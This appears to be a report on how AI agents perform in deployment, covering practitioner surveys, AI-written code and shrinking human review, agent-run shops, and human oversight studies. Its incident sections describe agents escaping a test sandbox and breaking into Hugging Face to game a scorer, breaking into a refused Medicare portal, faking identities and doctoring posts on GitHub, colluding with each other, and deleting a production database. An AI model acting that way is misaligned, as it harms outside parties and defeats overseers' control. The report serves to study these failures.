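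When the check is imperfect, a company can have people inspect a random sample of the results that passed. If they inspect 100 and all are sound, probably fewer than 3% of the results that passed are bad, though the company won't know which ones. It would also have to repeat the inspection whenever it changed the model, because a check that works on one generation of agents can pass far too many bad results from the next.

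## What deployed agents have done in practice

A company that deploys an agent can choose its tasks, limit its tools and have someone check its results, so deployed agents may do better than the same models do in tests. But their performance is harder to measure, because few companies grade every result and people often correct mistakes before anyone records them.

### What builders let their agents do

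Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Only 86 of the 306 had a system in production or in a pilot, and the figures on deployed agents rest on those 86. (The abstract of *Measuring Agents in Production* at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, gives only the smaller number.)

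Every survey question was optional, so most figures are based on even fewer answers. The finding that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes comes from 60 answers, and the finding that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation comes from 31. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could also name several evaluation methods, and 52% named a language model as judge, so the 74% measures how many teams use human checking, not how much of the checking people do. Some of that checking happens during development, so the figure also doesn't mean that a person approves each result.

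Ten steps are enough for a simple refund, but the agent in the mock shop could take up to 30. Many of these systems are also closer to workflows than to agents, because 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed test environment with strict automated checks.

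When Pan and colleagues asked about priorities in development, 38% of practitioners put core technical performance first, a category that covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%. Pan and colleagues then asked how unreliable agents reach production at all, and found that teams mostly restrict what the agent can do:

- Some agents can read but not write. One investigates faults in a live system and writes a report, and an engineer decides what to change.
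- Others make their changes in a test copy, and software checks the changes against fixed rules before they reach the real system.
- One team gives its agent a simplified set of commands that hides the details of the live system.
- Another gives the agent the same access rights as the person it is working for.
- Many teams start with their own employees, who can spot errors quickly and at less cost than customers. Employees make up 52% of the users of deployed agents.

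Most of these restrictions limit the harm a mistake can cause or make sure that someone sees it, but don't make the agent right more often. A fixed sequence of tasks probably does raise the success rate, because the model has fewer chances to choose a bad next step. Either way, a team's results depend on the restrictions as well as the model, much as scores on the Remote Labor Index depended on the critic.

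Some teams also have people review only some of the results. A language model scores its confidence in each result, experts review those with low scores, and the team checks a random sample of the rest. The scores may be poor at separating correct results from incorrect ones, as most agents' own confidence scores were in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, but the random sample helps the team detect this.

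Customer-facing agents work under the tightest limits. Developers give them fixed sequences of actions, let them search only selected documents, and require a person's approval at critical steps. The agent usually assists an employee, who makes the final decision. An agent that issued refunds without human review would be unusual among the systems in the study.

Pan and colleagues didn't measure how often the agents succeed, and many of the teams didn't know. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. In the survey, only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same work. Some teams said their agents were ten times as fast as people, but correctness is often harder to measure than speed. The team with the insurance system learns about errors only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

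These answers are also from 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Builders may now let agents take more steps, much as experienced users of Claude Code stop approving each action.

### Code that fewer people read

Programming is the main exception to slow feedback, because compilers and tests can check code within minutes. It is also the easiest work for outsiders to study, since software projects keep a dated record of every change and review.

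*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had no spending limit on commercial coding tools. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

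| | Before or early in the rollout | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Spending on Claude Code per developer per month | $42 | $856 |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level among the 564 developers with at least three active months, but that figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the same period. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months for other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use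 in April 2026. A simpler measure, the average gain since adoption, ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. Because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. This suggests that developers did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

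The company handled the extra code largely by having people read less of it. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If the share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% over the period, the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. Many of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. Late in the period, the company began to let software approve some changes.

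He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests merged fell only from 91% to 85%. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once reviewers approve more and comment less. Reviewers who approve without comment would let through the kind of change that METR's maintainers rejected even though it had passed the tests. The other two measures miss security holes, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, which may take longer than a few months to appear.

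He and colleagues left out pull requests from automated accounts, so a developer submitted every change they counted, usually after directing the tool that wrote it. The tools were therefore not quite operating unattended, but nearly a third of the changes involved no second person.

Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about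 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI were closed without any explicit review. Projects approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little stake in the code than when they came from core members, even though newcomers know the code least. Reviewing AI-written code can also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than code written by people. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds didn't change, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge.

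### From code to finished software

More code is useful only if it ends up in software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, using Microsoft's internal records of who used which tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did afterward.

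Developers' commits, or recorded sets of code changes, rose by 40% with tools that autocomplete lines of code. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on tasks alone brought it to 180%. That last step, the closest to unattended work, therefore raised commits by about 17% over the level with the earlier tools.

With all three kinds of tool, the gain shrinks at each stage towards a finished product:

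| What was counted | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. Someone has to review the pull requests and prepare the release, and faster code-writing doesn't make those people faster. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple), output at one stage is:

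Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the input from the previous stage and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, but making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because the people at that stage can't handle any more.

The same figures could mean that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. New apps have generally become more common since mid-2025 in the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, though one changed little. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen, and a growing share never find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the new apps are poor or customers need more time to find good ones. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, so it would miss any improvement there. And a release can contain more than it used to, so a 30% rise in releases could understate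 the gain.

If human review is the bottleneck, companies have a strong reason to remove it. The company that He and colleagues studied removed some of its review and produced more. Neither study can show whether the software is better or worse as a result.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. There is no set of tests for running a shop, and the experiment had no comparison shop with a human manager, so the results are better evidence about the kinds of mistakes agents make than about whether agents are good at business.

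In the first phase, in early 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money and that the steepest loss came after the agent bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost.

The agent found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful items. But it turned down easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would bear the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts,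 then brought them back within days. One night it began describing itself as a person, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and changed much of the scaffold. The shop also opened branches in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

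| Problem in the first phase | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted prices and delivery times without research | Instructions to check both before answering; better web search | Higher prices and longer waits, but realistic ones |
| Sold goods below cost | The stock system always showed what each item had cost | Fewer loss-making weeks, together with the other changes |
| Gave discounts and free items to anyone who pressed for them | A second agent, the "CEO", had to approve financial decisions | Discounts fell by about 80% and gifts by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |

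Anthropic considers the enforced procedures one of the most useful changes. The second agent helped much less. It refused over a hundred requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic thinks it had many of the same blind spots. A separate agent for custom merchandise did better, partly because it had a distinct job.

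Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. Anthropic also reports that the employees buying from the agent had grown tired of pressing it for discounts, which would have helped profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

No stock system would have caught the remaining errors. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and declared that an employee had become the company's real CEO. In each case someone at Anthropic or Andon Labs stepped in. The agent also couldn't pay for purchases itself, so a person saw every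 order first. People attended to the project throughout, and its profits depend partly on human help that doesn't appear in the accounts.

Anthropic also gave the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the setups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they persuaded the agent to give away its whole stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

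The second agent's approvals are the most informative result for a shop that lets an agent handle refunds. When the agents could no longer hand out discounts freely, they gave money away as refunds and credits instead. The shop would therefore need a limit in code on the combined total of discounts, refunds and credits.

### A shop on a real street

Andon Labs has since moved to shops and cafés that serve the public. Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026, managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on a Claude model. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. They say they want to find out, before other companies try the same thing, how much autonomy an agent can responsibly have.

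Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the agent running a San Francisco store chooses the products and sets the prices. It also hired painters by phone and interviewed job candidates, though it didn't always tell the candidates that it was an AI. Attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

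The AI-run shop in San Francisco had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in the Ukrainian-language bzh.life article *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. The article also says the agent ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend. The agent estimates that the shop needs to take in about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day.

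A new shop can lose money in its first weeks even under a human manager, so the April loss is weak evidence against the agent. The later reports are worse for the agent. In September, a reporter from the news site SFGate found no customers in the shop, according to Slashdot. t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) reported that the shop was still losing money, although its staff were content.

In August, the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that someone first had to remind the agent of the policy it had written. Many managers would have made the same decision sooner. But an agent that loses track of its own rules may also enforce them against one employee and not another, which would be unfair.

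Humans were involved in decisions at Andon Market, at least as it ran in April, although Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human decision-makers. Andon Labs is the legal employer, and its staff handle personnel matters and make sure employees get paid if the agent cancels a shift. The weekend staffing changed after the agent discussed it with the team. These arrangements are good for the employees, but they mean that Andon Labs' staff are partly responsible for the shop's results.

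### What the published record leaves out

Pan and colleagues found that 83% of survey respondents who had compared an agent with an alternative preferred the agent, but most of them had decided to keep it. They set out to study successful deployments and found respondents through events, online courses and their own professional networks. A team that had abandoned its pilot wouldn't be among the 86 respondents, and companies that give up on an agent have little reason to tell anyone.

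Companies can also publish only the results they like. Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop, and Andon Labs' business is testing agents, so neither is a neutral judge. Their accounts of failure are easier to believe than their accounts of progress, because the failures embarrass them. However, the evidence can also make agents look worse than they are. Anthropic's employees and the newspaper's reporters were trying to make the shopkeeper misbehave, which is a much harder test than serving ordinary customers. Stories about tungsten cubes and blue blazers also spread more widely than reports of correct orders.

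Studies by outside researchers reduce this problem but don't remove it. He et al. could freely analyse the records of the company they studied, but they had to keep it anonymous and can't share the data, so nobody else can check the figures. The company had generous budgets, many new projects and managers who wanted AI to succeed, so He et al. treat their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an average. In the company's older projects, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Demirer et al. cover far more developers but have much less information about each one's work.

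The work that people do after an agent acts is the hardest to see. A count of merged pull requests includes changes that a reviewer spent an hour improving. The shopkeeper's accounts don't include the wages of the people who cancelled its contracts and corrected its announcements. Similarly, a company might report that its agent settled 80% of refund requests without a clerk, when some of those customers had given up, phoned the shop or disputed the charge with their bank. The figure would be much more informative if the company also reported how many customers came back about the same order, how many refunds it later had to correct, and how many hours its staff spent on both.

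## Unauthorised and harmful actions

An agent can do damage while working on a task, whether or not it finishes. If it only fails to issue a refund, the customer often ends up where she started, and a clerk sorts it out after she complains. But an agent might issue the correct refund and accidentally delete another customer's order. A check that looks only at the refund would then record a success.

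### Scope, severity and reversibility

An agent's authorised scope is the set of systems, data and actions that the person or organisation in charge has allowed it to use. This can be much narrower than what the agent is able to do. In the mock shop, for example, the tools let the agent process a return without the customer's confirmation, which the policy forbids. The shop can also only authorise access to what it controls. It can give the agent access to its own database, but access to the courier's database requires the courier's permission.

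Severity is how much harm an action does. Reversibility is how completely, quickly and cheaply someone can undo it. A $5 refund to a gift card does little harm but may be impossible to undo. Deleting a customer database is severe but reversible if there is a good backup. Some harm can't be undone at all. In early 2026, an agent published a post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Deleting such a post doesn't undo its effect on people who have already read it.

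Harmful actions can come about in three ways:

- The agent makes a mistake while doing something it is allowed to do. For example, it refunds $54.04 to a customer who paid $45.04.
- The agent goes beyond its scope to complete its task. It needs proof of delivery, so it logs in to the courier's system with a password it found in an old email.
- An outsider induces the action. A customer writes that a manager has approved a double refund, and the agent pays it.

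Outsiders can talk an agent into harmful actions, as reporters did when they persuaded Anthropic's shopkeeping agent to give away its stock. A limit in code on the size of refunds would help with mistakes and persuasive customers, but it wouldn't stop an agent from entering a courier's system without permission.

### Two failures in commercial products

In July 2025, a coding assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, one used by a live service. Rabanser and colleagues note that the assistant had been instructed not to do this. They also mention that Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation.

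Neither action required hacking. The Replit agent already had enough access to delete the database, and only a written instruction prohibited it from doing so. The mock shop's confirmation rule has the same weakness.

The cases with the most detailed public records come from tests by AI developers and a government institute, not from products. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so these cases are weaker evidence of how often a commercial agent would misbehave. But the agents acted on real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

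### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were supposed to work in isolated environments. They could install software from an internal server but were not authorised to use the internet. They escaped through flaws in that server and used login details that other people had left exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13 they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

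OpenAI invited outside investigators, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through the internal server, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be exploited. Some joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

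The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the automated scorer to read their records and disqualify any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions.

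Hugging Face was the main victim. OpenAI says the agents also attacked one other outside service, and that its own customers' data was unaffected. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, although it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the break-in ended, and told Hugging Face the next day.

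OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI shut down the internal server after finding that agents had taken control of it, but resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. The company has since announced tighter network controls, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, changes to training and a central process for responding to incidents.

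### The Australian Medicare portal

In another OpenAI test, an agent with internet access had a much more ordinary task: researching public spending on medicine. The Australian government publishes aggregate figures through a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament in November. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from a different government body and failed. It then broke into the Medicare portal, where it retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had been telling the agent "no" and that the agent found a way around the blocks.

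The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. The non-public material included file names and parts of the portal's internal program files. Even so, the action was out of scope, because OpenAI had no right to authorise it and the portal had refused access.

The government didn't notice the break-in. OpenAI had recorded it by August 12, after reviewing what it describes as billions of test and training runs. On September 10, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff first saw the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts".

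The responsible minister has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. In November, the government accepted all the recommendations of a review it had ordered, including mandatory reporting of such incidents, and said it would create a regulator, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### False identities on GitHub

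The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do before their public release. In late July 2026, it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Nobody had told the agents not to contact people outside the test.

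In the most serious run, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

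The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI is now restricting internet access in these tests, adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checking that each task can be solved in the intended way. It admits that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding.

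### What is known about frequency

Rabanser and colleagues used the airline tasks in τ-bench to measure how often agents break rules in routine work. They checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong sum, failed to verify a customer's identity, or let a customer talk them out of following the policy. Charging or refunding the wrong sum was the most common violation for every model. Princeton University's results page gives a violation rate of 5.1% for GPT-5.2. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 similar requests a day would break a rule on about 51 of them.

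Most of these violations are mistakes the agent makes while using access it was given. τ-bench can't measure how often agents break into other systems, because the airline's tools give them no way to do so. A low violation rate on the test should therefore do little to reassure a company whose agent has a web browser.

AISI's figures come closer to measuring this. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Mythos 5, which gives these rates per run:

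| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Treating the runs as independent puts the true rate for Mythos 5 under these conditions between about 11% and 35%. The range should be wider, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The rate also applies only to a hard hacking task with the filters off, so it doesn't show that an agent processing a shop's refunds would create false identities on GitHub one time in five.

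Lists of incidents can't show how often incidents occur per run, because they don't include the total number of runs. Ten break-ins would be alarming in 1,000 runs but very rare in ten million. A growing list may not show that agents are getting worse. If companies run agents ten times as often and incidents triple, the rate per run falls by 70%.

How often agents overstep is best measured among runs in which they could have done so, and ideally among those in which their task gave them some reason to. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, but many of them probably gave the agent no opportunity to reach an outside system. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, at most 3.5% of them joined the attack. But the agents recruited each other, so this percentage isn't the chance that a single agent would have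 attacked Hugging Face on its own.

The lists are also incomplete. The Medicare portal's owners learned of the break-in only because OpenAI told them. According to The Standard, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches. A company whose agent damages the company's own records has even less reason to disclose it.

A rare event can still matter to a company that uses agents heavily. If an agent oversteps once in 100,000 runs, a company that runs it 1,000 times a day should expect it to happen about every 100 days.

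### Configuration errors or the pursuit of goals

One explanation for the incidents in tests is that the testers set things up badly. AISI left internet access open and gave some agents instructions that wrongly implied they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and let them share login details for the internal server. Both had turned off safeguards that products normally have, and OpenAI says its products' guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If this explanation is right, better test design should mostly solve the problem.

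The other explanation is that the models keep pursuing an assigned goal after they should have stopped, which doesn't require any wish to do harm. An agent that keeps looking for a solution after every sensible approach has failed will eventually try approaches that nobody wanted.

AISI found that some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended, and it concludes that the faulty instructions do "not fully explain" the behaviour. The Medicare case is also hard to explain by bad configuration alone, because an agent with an ordinary research question broke into a website that had refused it access.

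Configuration also doesn't seem to be the whole cause, since five of the seven models never overstepped with the internet open and the filters off. However, some of those five may have lacked the skill to try. The faulty instructions would also explain part of the difference between models if they happened to be more common in runs of Mythos 5.

Goal pursuit doesn't fully explain the agents' misbehaviour. AISI's agents stayed within scope in 112 of 122 runs, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the attack. Those that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. This is strong evidence that the set-up affected which agents misbehaved.

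It is also unclear how well the agents understood what they were doing. AISI can't say when its agent recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes. An agent that thought the GitHub maintainer was part of a simulation would have made a different kind of error from one that knew he was real. Misunderstanding is a weaker excuse for the agents that acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and joined anyway.

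The two explanations may be connected through training. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the message system in July ran on a research model it had trained while an earlier message system and unintended internet access were available. A configuration error in May might therefore have helped produce the behaviour that caused the damage in July. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment (the model's goals and behaviour) as of security.

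Both causes seem to have been necessary. Hugging Face would have been safe from these agents if the network had really been closed, or if the model had stopped when it ran out of permitted options. But "configuration error" understates the problem in OpenAI's case. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, whereas OpenAI had tried to block it, and its agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about and that the company therefore couldn't have fixed beforehand.

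The developer usually controls how the model is trained, but a deployer can limit an agent's access and test how it responds to being blocked. The shop could give its agent several hundred refund requests that it can't complete within its scope, such as orders whose records are missing, and count how often it tries something forbidden instead of handing the case to a clerk. If it never does so in 300 varied requests, the rate on such requests is probably below 1%. The shop would have to run these tests in a sealed copy of its systems, and an agent that recognises a test may still behave differently with real customers.

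## What human oversight can and cannot catch

A common safeguard against agents' mistakes and unauthorised actions is human oversight. It makes an unreliable agent safe only if the overseer sees the harmful action, has time to consider it, can tell that it is wrong, and can stop or reverse it. If any of these conditions fails, the action goes through as it would have without oversight.

The person stops a harmful action only if all four conditions hold. If each holds for 90% of harmful actions, independently of the others, the person stops about 66% of them. An agent that mishandles 5% of refunds would still mishandle about 1.7% with this oversight. That is a large improvement, but a similar reduction in errors may not be enough for a hospital.

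### Watching a machine that usually works

The classic argument against relying on a human monitor is about chemical plants and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that engineers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave the operators whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. This usually includes emergencies. Bainbridge gives several reasons to expect people to do this job badly:

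- Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- Skills fade without use. The first monitors of an automated plant used to run it by hand, but their successors never will have.
- People need time to understand the current situation. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant, and someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that.
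- If a computer does the job because human judgment isn't good enough for it, a person can't reliably judge whether its decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

The last point applies to only some of the work agents do. A clerk can judge a refund well, and checking a result is sometimes much easier than producing it. The points about attention and skill seem to apply more widely. A clerk who no longer handles refunds will gradually forget the odd cases in the returns policy, which are the ones an agent is likely to get wrong.

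Psychologists distinguish two ways people rely too much on machines. Automation complacency is monitoring a system too little because it usually works, and automation bias is accepting its output without adequate checking. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained them as effects of limited attention. They found that experts are affected as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training doesn't eliminate the problem. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, which is a problem for oversight of agents because people often delegate a task so that they can do something else.

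*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make these old problems worse. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and its frequent requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", where users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper recommends that developers add deliberate pauses at important points, and that employers rotate overseers and make sure they keep practising their skills. Because this position paper draws heavily on research into other kinds of automation, it is better evidence that the risk is plausible than that it is large.

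People also catch things that no procedure anticipates. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes safety specialists for treating variation in human performance as a liability when few of their own solutions would work without it. For example, the GitHub maintainer in AISI's test refused malicious code from an agent that nobody had assigned him to oversee.

### How many errors reviewers catch

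To measure what human oversight catches, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two it had a silent fault, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on unusual input. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

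Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they found the fault and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

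Beginners resolved 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. Results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their first solutions turned out. Participants' alertness may fade quickly. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

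Real reviewers could do better or worse than the participants did. Two thirds of the tasks contained a fault, so the participants had much more reason to be suspicious than a clerk whose agent is nearly always right. But they also had less at stake than a professional who has to work with the code afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on overseeing AI for being either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and this experiment used such tasks.

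*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can miss the errors of a web-browsing agent. In the study, 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. In another task, a participant hadn't seen the agent add items to a shopping cart and believed its log, which listed three items, although the cart held only two.

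One proposed remedy is to show people more clearly what the machine did. According to slides hosted by NASA, transparency can reduce the problems people have when automation fails. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested one version of this, an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong.

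| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Twelve people are too few to rule out a real gain in accuracy. But the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying, and the researchers suspect green ticks beside the requirements contributed to it. The ticks were based on the agent's record, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick.

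### How people oversee agents when they can choose

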